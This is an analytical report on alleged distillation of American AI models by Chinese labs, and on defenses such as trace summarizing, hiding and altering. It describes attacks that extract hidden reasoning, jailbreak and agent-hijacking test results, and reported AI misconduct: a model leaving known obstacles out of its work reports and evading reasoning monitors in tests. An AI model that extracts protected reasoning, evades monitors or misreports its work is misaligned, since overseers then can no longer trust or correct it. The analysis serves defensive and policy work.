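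OpenAI published less. Johnson notes that its post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to add any "for security reasons". That concern is reasonable, because detailed evidence would help the next operator avoid detection. The agencies' account of DeepSeek and Moonshot lists the models and skills the two companies allegedly copied, but doesn't explain how the agencies know.

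The accusers agree with one another, which is some evidence for their claims. OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. But Anthropic shares its technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, so the agencies may partly be repeating what the companies told them. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusations, because it competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips.

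Providers can see requests more easily than what someone does with the answers, so it is more credible that people at these companies sent the requests than that the answers shaped a particular released model. However, Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, which would have given Anthropic an unusually direct view of the training. Anthropic also says Alibaba turned Claude's traces into SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not estimate how much the traces improved those models.

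None of the three companies had responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations and that DeepSeek had not replied to a question sent outside office hours.

China's government has answered more fully. In July, the commerce ministry said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. After the agencies' advisory, the ministry called the new claims groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to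 self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The commerce ministry also defended distillation as a neutral and common practice, which challenges the American description of the conduct more than the claim that it happened. The ministry accused American companies of distilling Chinese models but named none, so its accusation has even less published support than Anthropic's claims.

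### Teachers that came out after their students

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used "to train their R1 and V3 models". Most of the listed models came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | *January 2025* |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
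| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the twelve models could not have helped train the original R1. The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI release. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

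The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" as names for whole series. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 that August, and could have trained either one on outputs from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews. But Sonnet 4.5 came out after both, and Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 all came out after the period the agencies give for this distillation, late 2024 to mid-2025.

Despite the error, DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o for the original models and the others for later ones. But the error suggests that the agencies merged evidence from different periods without checking which teacher could have trained which student, so their claims about particular models need support from other sources. Their list for Moonshot also has an odd entry, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model with open weights under a permissive license, so Moonshot could have trained on its outputs without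 using disguised accounts.

The dispute over Kimi K3 also centers on timing. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, a charge that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already made in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee's sarcastic reply that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 followed on July 15.

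The reply is evidence against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. K3 could still have had a late round of supervised fine-tuning on Fable's answers, because training on a small set of traces this way can take less than an hour.

Anthropic's September report, published two days after the advisory, is a bigger problem for the charge. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable. It describes Zhipu targeting Fable and giving up when the model's cyber safeguards got in the way. In the Moonshot case, nearly all the relayed requests went to Claude's Opus models. Anthropic presents its cases as selected examples, so Moonshot may also have used Fable, but Anthropic is the provider best placed to confirm this and does not do so in the report.

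### How much the copying contributed

Even complete logs of the requests wouldn't show how much the extracted data improved the finished model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank that regards the practice as a serious threat, explains that measuring this would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the extracted data and once without it. A researcher would need the developer's starting model, its private training data and the extracted text, which is scattered across several American hosts. Outsiders have none of these, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

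Analysts also cannot infer distillation from benchmark scores. Chinese models come closer to American ones on software and science tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern, because software and science skills may be easier to copy, but so could a decision to focus limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

The Decoder makes an inference of this kind about Kimi K3, which scores well on general tests but poorly on cyberattacks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks, which may explain K3's weakness. This is plausible, because Anthropic's account of Zhipu's failed attempt on Fable shows that such blocks can affect what a distiller collects. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into cyber skills, which would produce the same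 scores.

CNAS still argues that distillation must matter a great deal, mainly because capable companies in a highly competitive market would not invest so much in it for nothing. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe a reliance on shortcuts, and the small size of China's industry for expert training data. These are good reasons to think that distillation helps. The agencies claim, based on its scale and sophistication, that it is the core of these companies' work. The evidence doesn't establish that, because a cheap technique can be worth using even if it adds only a little.

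CNAS's comparison of scale also needs correcting. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI puts R1's entire SFT dataset at 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even a three-way split of the extracted tokens would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude". On Lambert's estimate, a third of the tokens would be about 50 to 133 billion, or roughly 8 to 21 times R1's dataset.

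DeepSeek had only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset, whereas an equal split would have given each company 8 to 21 times as many tokens as that dataset. The later count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is far larger, but it dates from a year and a half after R1.

### "Unlikely to retain those safeguards"

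Anthropic's argument that these campaigns endanger the public depends on whether safeguards survive distillation. In February, it wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that keep people from using AI to develop bioweapons or attack networks. In September, it wrote without qualification that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". It published no safety test of a distilled model with either statement.

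The claim is true of external safeguards, such as Claude's classifiers and account checks, and needs no test there. When applied to refusals, it is a prediction about the student's parameters, and some controlled experiments support it while others contradict it.

The word "retain" is also misleading because it suggests that the student started with Claude's safeguards. Qwen and Kimi start from their developers' own base models, which have few trained refusals to lose. The useful comparison is between the released model and the same model trained without Claude's text. This is the impossible experiment CNAS described, but with safety measured instead of capability.

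### Government tests of the released models

Outsiders can test the finished models. The most detailed official results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model and date of test | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Offensive cyber work |
|---|---|---|---|
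| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Harmful detail in 95–100% of jailbreak tests, against 5–12% for US models | 12 times as likely as US models | Well behind the best US model |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Refused most malicious cyber requests; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models | No successes with public attacks | Never refused on 10 exploit tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Attempted exploits and network attacks |

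Hijacking is prompt injection aimed at an agent, for example through an email it reads. The jailbreak figures for DeepSeek come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek models had. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as evading security software. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one, which often made the model's answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

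GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. It never refused on the ten tasks that CAISI took from ExploitBench, the benchmark OpenAI used to compare traces with summaries. A model can thus refuse almost every request that states bad intent and still do the underlying work when the request doesn't mention a victim, which a benchmark made only of blunt requests would not detect.

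The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, but the evaluators had switched off those models' external safeguards, so the assessment compares the models' skills but not their refusals.

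Much other official testing also measures skill. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber, software, science and mathematics, and its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones. Publication can also be slow. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. None of these evaluations focuses mainly on Alibaba or MiniMax, which have the highest counts in Anthropic's September and February reports.

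### Distillation, neglect or open weights

A low score in these tests has at least three possible causes, and the easiest to overlook is how the evaluators ran the models. CAISI downloaded the GLM and DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own servers, without any filters the developers might use in their own services. In the safeguard evaluations, it tested the closed American models as the public gets them, with classifiers on. The GLM-5.2 results therefore compare one model's trained refusals with another company's whole system.

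A filter can account for a large difference in how often models give unsafe answers. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, the company's filter lowered R1's rate of unsafe answers by almost as many points as separated the DeepSeek and American models in CAISI's tests.

CAISI's comparison is still fair for a user who is deciding which model is harder to misuse. Open weights come without a filter, and anyone can also train the refusals away, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The results are much less useful for judging whether distillation weakened the refusals.

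Filters probably don't explain the whole difference between the American models and DeepSeek's. One of the American models in the 2025 tests, gpt-oss, also has open weights. If TechRepublic's range of 5–12% includes gpt-oss, a developer can release an open-weight model that resists common jailbreaks without an external filter, and the difference between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models would come from training.

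The amount of safety training is a strong candidate explanation, since DeepSeek rewarded harmlessness only late in R1's training. A comparison of Chinese models also supports it. American accusers say that DeepSeek and Z.ai both distilled American models heavily, yet CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. If distillation reliably removed refusals, GLM-5.2 should have lost them too. Z.ai may have done more safety training, or it may have copied some of Claude's refusals along with its reasoning. We can't tell which from the scores.

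The release dates are also evidence against distillation as the main cause of R1's weakness. R1 came out before Claude 3.7 and seven other models on the agencies' list, so training on those models did not make it easy to jailbreak. It could still have learned from GPT-4o or earlier models, or from the OpenAI answers in its web data.

The accused companies also appear to choose which behaviors to copy. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, a developer could use the same method to train a model to steer away from questions about nerve agents.

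Differences in safety training and external filters explain the test results at least as well as damage from distillation does. The best evidence that training on traces can weaken refusals still comes from controlled experiments with models such as s1.1, whose developers added no safety training afterwards. A company that trains on millions of traces could still end up with a fairly safe model if it then adds serious safety training, while a company that skips this step could end up with an unsafe model even if it never trained on another model's traces.

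Independent auditors also have trouble separating causes. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compares K3 on Moonshot's own service with the open weights on another company's servers. The hosted version had its filter and reasoning on, while the other had no filter and reasoning off. The comparison of the two products is useful, but it can't isolate the filter's effect, because turning reasoning on or off can also change how often a model refuses.

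OpenAI and Anthropic could supply better evidence. Both have their own models' full reasoning traces, and both report training student models on their models' outputs to measure gains in dangerous capability. It would take little extra work to test how often the same student models refuse harmful requests before and after training, which would measure the effect on safeguards instead of predicting it.

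### Models that call themselves by another model's name

Some observers look for signs of distillation in what a model says about itself. Soon after its release, for example, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. A student model trained on a teacher's conversations may well learn the teacher's name, so this is evidence of copying, but it is weak evidence because there are several other explanations, some of them innocent.

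ChatGPT was the first model to become famous, so its name is all over the web. A base model trained on thousands of pages of ChatGPT's answers may continue "I am" with "ChatGPT" even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code also start each session with instructions that identify the model, so another company's model running inside the tool may repeat that description. Conversely, the agencies report that MiniMax inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

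According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period, and DeepSeek also relayed requests from selected users of coding tools. A customer who asked "Kimi" for its name during that time might therefore have reached Claude, which truthfully gave its own name. That reply would be evidence of relaying but would reveal nothing about Kimi's training.

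Relaying could distort safety tests too. UK AISI and CAISI first published their K3 results on July 23, before the planned release of the weights, so they probably tested a hosted copy. Claude's public service is unlikely to have been answering them, because K3 complied with requests to build exploits and Anthropic's classifiers block much of that work. But testers who found a hosted model unusually cautious would need to rule out relaying, most simply by running downloaded weights.

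The strength of the sign depends on how much more often distilled models use the wrong name than other models do. Write $D$ for "the developer distilled this teacher" and $N$ for "the model gives the teacher's name". Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(\text{not } D \mid N)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(N \mid \text{not } D)}$$

To use invented figures, if 50% of distilled models sometimes give the teacher's name, and 40% of other models do so because of web text, the ratio of the two rates is 1.25. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a model was distilled should then raise that probability to only about 56% after seeing it give the teacher's name. If the rate among other models were only 5%, the probability would rise to about 91%. Nobody has good figures for either rate, and both surely vary with the name given. "ChatGPT" is a weaker sign of distillation than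 the name of a model released a few weeks before the student's training ended.

If a model doesn't identify itself as Claude, that is even weaker evidence about whether it was trained on Claude's outputs. A developer can find and delete or replace every mention of "Claude" and "Anthropic" in its training data in minutes, so a careful distiller would leave no such trace. A developer that did not distill Claude might still appear to have done so if it carelessly left these names in its web data. The most useful check would be to run the downloaded weights with no system prompt, ask the model what it is in many phrasings and languages, and compare the answers with those of an earlier model from the same developer.

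Even a clear positive result would be evidence only about the model's origin. A student model trained on thousands of Claude's answers about software can learn to introduce itself as Claude even if none of those answers is a refusal.

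## Publishing, summarizing or hiding traces

A provider that can't prove afterwards who trained on its model's outputs has to protect the model's reasoning before anyone collects it. It can show summaries of the traces, hide them, or alter them so that a student model learns less from them. Someone who wants others to use the traces can publish them in full, and can also add safety reasoning data or a report on how student models trained on the traces behave.

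| Choice | What it protects | From whom or what | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | Users' ability to check the model's work | Errors and misbehaving agents | Anyone can train on the reasoning |
| Summaries | Part of the model's skill | Distillers who use only what the provider shows | Readers lose detail, and a summary can be wrong |
| Hidden traces | More of the skill, and private information in the reasoning | Distillers, and people who obtain leaked transcripts | Outsiders can't check the reasoning |
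| Altered traces | The skill, while the trace stays readable | Distillers who don't notice the change | The trace is no longer an accurate record |
| Full traces with safety data or a report | The refusals of models trained on them | Careless developers, but not malicious ones | More testing, and perhaps more refusals of harmless requests |

Hiding a commercial model's traces does little to preserve other models' refusals. The s1.1 models lost their refusals after training on traces from R1, which anyone with enough hardware can generate. Hiding traces mainly protects the commercial model's skills from being copied, including its skill at dangerous tasks.

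### How much a summary withholds

In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, the student trained on full traces beat the one trained on summaries by 8 to 10 points at the largest budget. Anthropic found a similar gap on ordinary software work, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The report doesn't include the student's score before training, so it isn't clear how much of the gain the summaries prevented.

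The protection also depends on the distiller's skill. Researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so an amateur may get little from either kind of text. A skilled team may get more from summaries than the companies' tests suggest. Kopiczko and colleagues did so by placing the summaries outside the thinking block.

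Summarizing traces can also make them less useful to honest readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that summaries can introduce false statements and obscure important logical steps.

### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

A customer's software sends the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that the model can read it. Attackers exploited this by altering the surrounding conversation until the model wrote the reasoning out. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the operation OpenAI made public in September, attackers moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had a model transcribe it.

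OpenAI ties its newest models' reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that follows. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read a newer model's reasoning. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse extraction attempts, using past successful attacks as examples, and runs classifiers on inputs and outputs. The output classifiers cover the values a model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

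To test these defenses, OpenAI had six AI models attack them. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see, and changed their approach in response to the replies. The last two columns are calculated from the published success rates, assuming each success gives one usable trace.

| Reasoning targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defenses | Attempts for 1,000 traces, before | After |
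|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% | about 1,900 | 500,000 |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 4,400 | about 111,000 |

A distiller who once needed a few thousand attempts to collect enough traces for a model like s1.1 would now need at least 100,000. Some of the campaigns Anthropic describes involved millions of exchanges, though, so checks on single requests wouldn't stop a patient distiller. The provider also has to close the accounts before they make that many attempts. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Anthropic has closed some within two hours of an attack.

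The two success rates in each row come from different generations of models with different defenses, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of any one defense. A human team might also find a method that the six attacking models missed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) instead gives an estimate for real traffic. "Early evidence" suggests that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data, a level "10 to 100 times lower" as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The range is wide, since distillers would get ten times as much data after a 90% drop as after a 99% drop. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. According to 日本時事新聞, the estimate covers Anthropic's own platform, so it would not include distillers who moved to another cloud service.

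Cutting the data by 90% can reduce what students learn by less than 90%. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the student stopped improving on some tasks after about 500 examples. A company that had been collecting a million traces would still collect 10,000 after a 99% cut.

OpenAI's document doesn't include the rate at which its defenses block legitimate requests by mistake, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic puts its own rate below 0.1%, but the news coverage of its post mentions no controlled extraction test like OpenAI's. That coverage also mentions no experiment by either company on how much a student model could still learn from the traces that get through.

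### What honest developers pay

Software that runs long conversations often edits them, for example by replacing old messages with a summary, shortening a tool's output or changing the instructions midway. GPT-6.2 Astra then loses the reasoning that came after the edited part and has to redo it, which costs more, takes longer and can make its answers worse. OpenAI advises developers to add only to the end of a conversation, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations.

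Anthropic's API is stricter by default. According to *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's notice to developers, the API returns an error if anything before the encrypted reasoning has changed. Developers can drop the reasoning instead, but the notice warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for. The rule covers every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, because new accounts show the most abuse.

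One of the changes restricts the use of reasoning on several models to the account that created it or a linked account. This benefits customers because a leaked transcript is less likely to expose private information in the reasoning. It also means distillers can't easily move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

Even with a false-block rate below 0.1%, most blocked requests could be honest, because honest requests probably far outnumber attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches it. At a false-block rate of exactly 0.1%, the classifier would also block about ten honest requests, so ten of every eleven blocks would be mistakes. Those mistakes would probably mostly affect people who often ask models about their reasoning, such as safety researchers. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated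 attempts expensive, so some honest customers pay for requests that return nothing.

Providers also lose money when they block distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic said publicly it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers' requests, which involved trillions of tokens. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider that doesn't block them earns more, and those who are blocked can switch to a less protected model. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies generally have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. OpenAI shares signs of distillation with other companies and advises them to keep records of successful attacks and try them again after every update.

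### Traces that teach badly

A provider could also show a trace that a person can follow but a student model learns little from. Researchers call this antidistillation. One early method, Antidistillation Sampling, makes the teacher favor tokens that harm a stand-in student. Another, Defensive Output Generation, retrains the teacher's final layer for the same purpose.

Hartman and colleagues show that both leave visible damage. The first method can produce nonsense words and endless repetition, and the second can make a trace change topic abruptly. A distiller can filter out such traces or request new ones. Hartman and colleagues therefore include detectability in their definition of the problem. The provider looks for a set of altered traces $\tilde D^*$ that satisfies

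$$\tilde D^* = \arg\max_{\tilde D \in \mathcal{B}} \; \inf_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(A(\tilde D); x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of alterations the provider allows itself, such as those that keep the KL divergence from the original teacher small. $A$ is the distiller's training method, chosen from a set $\mathcal{F}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the trained student's loss on a question $x$. The provider wants this loss to be as high as possible even when the distiller uses the best available method, which may include cleaning the data.

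Hartman and colleagues' own method, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), is a practical shortcut rather than a solution to that equation. Thought anchors are sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of a trace. TARS works in four steps:

1. It finds the teacher's attention heads that keep returning to a few earlier sentences.
2. It scores each sentence by how much attention those heads give it from later in the trace.
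3. It sorts the sentences by type, such as planning, doubt, checking or calculation.
4. It deletes a limited number of them, beginning with those that plan, express doubt or check the work.

The deletions happen after the teacher has finished, so they don't change its final answer. In Hartman and colleagues' tests, TARS consistently hindered distillation into four student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

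The explanation for this is less certain. TARS assumes that students pick up the teacher's anchors from its traces. On mathematics traces, the correlation between a Llama student's ranking of the sentences and the teacher's was 0.70 before training and 0.78 after, so most of the agreement didn't come from distillation.

Such protection may also be temporary. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defenses that look effective right after distillation fail once the attacker trains the student model further.

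TARS also deletes the sentences that are most useful to someone checking the model's work. If the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake" and TARS removed it, the reader would see a confident argument where the model had expressed doubt. TARS could also make a student model reason worse without making it safer. The study's results don't rule this out, because its benchmarks don't test refusals.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a broader version of this approach, in which American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the distiller gains less. The agencies also report that distillers already use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. The approach would therefore work best against distillers who skip these checks. Honest customers mistaken for distillers would also have little reason to run them, so they might not notice the altered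 responses.

For those customers, a hidden alteration is much worse than a block. A software company with heavy, repetitive traffic might receive slightly faulty code and never learn why. If it were visibly blocked, it could complain or use another model. If a provider were known to alter answers secretly, all its customers would also have reason to wonder whether an ordinary mistake was deliberate.

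There is a precedent for limits that users can't see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude Fable 5 would be less effective on requests about building frontier language models, and that users would not be told. Users could, however, see Anthropic's measures against distillation.

### What hiding costs oversight

People can catch problems in traces that they would miss in answers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues from a developer's point of view that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that a trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Customers who can't see the trace may find out only after the agent has deleted something.

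A model's final report on its work is a poor substitute for its reasoning trace. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says OpenAI's own evaluations found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A customer who relies on such a report may therefore miss what they most need to know.

Safety research also depends on open traces. Yong and Bach could study self-jailbreaking sentence by sentence because s1.1 shows all its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found harmful plans in traces that ended in refusals. Neither team could have done this with a model that shows only summaries, so a rule that hid all traces would also have hidden these problems.

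Hiding traces also favors the companies that already have the strongest models. They can still train smaller models on their own traces, which universities and new companies can't do even where no contract forbids it. No one outside these companies can check their evidence about the traces, as in OpenAI's test of Astra's traces.

Supporters of hiding traces can answer that traces are an unreliable record. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Mowshowitz expects monitoring of reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters most, but agrees that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some sabotage. An imperfect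 record is still useful, and the provider's own monitoring has the same weakness.

A better argument for hiding traces is that publishing them could make them more misleading. A company whose customers read every trace has a reason to train its model to write presentable ones. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such training can make a model's misbehavior look unintentional or keep observers from noticing it. Later models whose training starts with these traces could partly inherit the obscured reasoning. So might a model that another developer distills from them, so anyone who plans to distill a model should want to know whether its developer trained it to write presentable traces.

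A provider can also allow oversight without publishing its traces, by giving outside auditors supervised access to the full traces. This would meet much of the need for auditing, but the provider would choose the auditors and could end their access. Auditor access also wouldn't help a customer whose agent is misbehaving at that moment. New competitors can still use traces from open-weight models, though those models lag behind the best closed ones.

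The right choice therefore depends on the model. If a model is unusually good at cyberattacks, the case for hiding its traces from the public is strong, as long as independent auditors can read them. If open-weight models are equally capable, hiding the model's traces protects very little and still makes errors harder to catch.

### Before a release that nobody can recall

Publishers of open-weight models or trace datasets have to finish all their checks before release. Afterward, they have no accounts to close or API to repair, and they can't withdraw files that others have downloaded.

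The most useful check is to train a few students on the traces and compare each with its own starting model. The tests should include blunt requests, disguised ones, and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, with thinking both on and off. The publisher should use the chat template that later developers are likely to use, since the template alone changed one student's rise in ASR by more than 30 points. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether a result is stable. Training a student like s1.1 can take less than an hour, so these checks are practical for a small dataset.

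Publishers should also examine whole traces, not only the final answers, because a trace that ends in a refusal can still contain harmful plans or hesitation.

Keyword filtering can remove some openly harmful material, but student models in the agent study became destructive even though their training data had been filtered this way. Passing such a filter therefore does not show that a dataset is safe to train on.

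Removing whole subjects has more support. In the chemistry experiment, students gained much less dangerous capability when trained on more distant subjects. A publisher worried about chemical weapons could therefore leave out the closest subjects, although legitimate chemists would lose those traces too. It should then train students on the remaining data, remove their refusals as an attacker could, and measure what they can do.

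Adding safety reasoning data takes little effort, but the publisher has to test the combined dataset because some safety datasets make student models less safe or far too cautious. Mixing the safety examples into the main dataset would help developers who download it without thinking about safety, though a malicious developer can delete the examples in minutes.

The accompanying report should name the exact checkpoint that generated the traces, which may not be the released model, as with R1. It should also name the teacher's base model, because hidden traits pass most readily to students built on the same base. Finally, it should state how many traces the filters removed and why. Developers with a different starting model or training method would still have to run their own tests, but they would know what to compare their results with.

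## Terms of use, licenses and law

People who publish traces can advise later developers to test their student models, but nobody has to follow the advice. Contracts and laws can impose duties, at least in principle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict training on their models' outputs, and OpenAI and Anthropic justify this partly on safety grounds. One way to check that justification is to look at the conditions for getting permission, which should depend on whether the student has safeguards if the purpose is safety, or on whether it competes with the teacher if the purpose is commercial.

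### OpenAI's rules since November 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from using its models or outputs to train models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. Besides copying answers, customers may not have a GPT model write training tasks, build RL environments, score or rank a student model's attempts, or choose which examples the student sees. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader. Doing the same with a GPT model would break OpenAI's rules even if DeepSeek copied no traces.

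OpenAI separately forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by unauthorized access, reverse engineering or getting around safeguards, whatever the customer wants the reasoning for. Both bans also apply to people who do the work for someone else and never train a model themselves. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need its approval first, but those that only build GPT features into their own apps don't.

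As exceptions, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement let customers fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service, and train models that classify or organize data as long as they didn't distribute or sell them. Under that version, most policy changes also don't apply to order forms that a customer and OpenAI have already signed, so some large customers may still have the older, shorter rule against building models that "compete".

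OpenAI says the new rules address the risk that training on its outputs could transfer capabilities "without carrying those safeguards over". But the main ban depends on the student model's intended market. A developer who trains a rival chatbot on those outputs breaks the rule even if the chatbot refuses harmful requests more reliably than GPT does.

### Anthropic's and Google's terms

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the broadest ban. It forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs "without prior authorization from Anthropic", whether or not the model competes with Claude. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the policy to November 12, 2026 in its *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

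The commercial terms are narrower. According to ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*, customers may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, written for schools, repeat the clause. ConductAtlas points out that the commercial terms don't define a competing product.

Anthropic's advice to customers makes the rule harder to follow. *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as tools for summarizing text or detecting sentiment, but prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models". A developer who has Claude label 10,000 reviews as positive or negative and then trains a classifier to predict those labels is using outputs as training targets to build a tool that Anthropic lists as allowed.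 A cautious developer would ask for written permission.

Anthropic gives two reasons for its restrictions. First, it warns that models trained on Claude's outputs won't have Claude's safety measures and that it can't monitor how people use them. Second, it objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors. Both worries are reasonable, but only the second explains the list of permitted uses, because a summarizing tool trained on Claude's outputs would lack Claude's safeguards just as a chatbot would.

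Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bar customers from using the API "to develop models that compete with the Services". The terms also bar attempts to extract or replicate any component of the services, including the underlying models. The competition rule does not mention safety.

### Open-weight licenses

Licenses for open-weight models are much more permissive. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, a standard license for free software, and states that developers may distill the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and most open Qwen models are released under Apache 2.0, another standard software license, which doesn't restrict how people use a model's outputs. OpenAI's usage policies cover its services, so they wouldn't normally apply to someone running gpt-oss on private hardware.

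Meta's licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred developers from using outputs to improve other large language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this, but if developers distribute the new model, its name must begin with "Llama". Even this simple condition seems hard to enforce. For example, DeepSeek built a student model on Llama 3.3 and named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which does not begin with "Llama".

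| Terms | May a developer train a rival general model on the outputs? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's services | Not without approval | OpenAI must agree to an exception |
| Anthropic's services | Not without approval | Anthropic must authorize it |
| Google's Gemini API | No | None |
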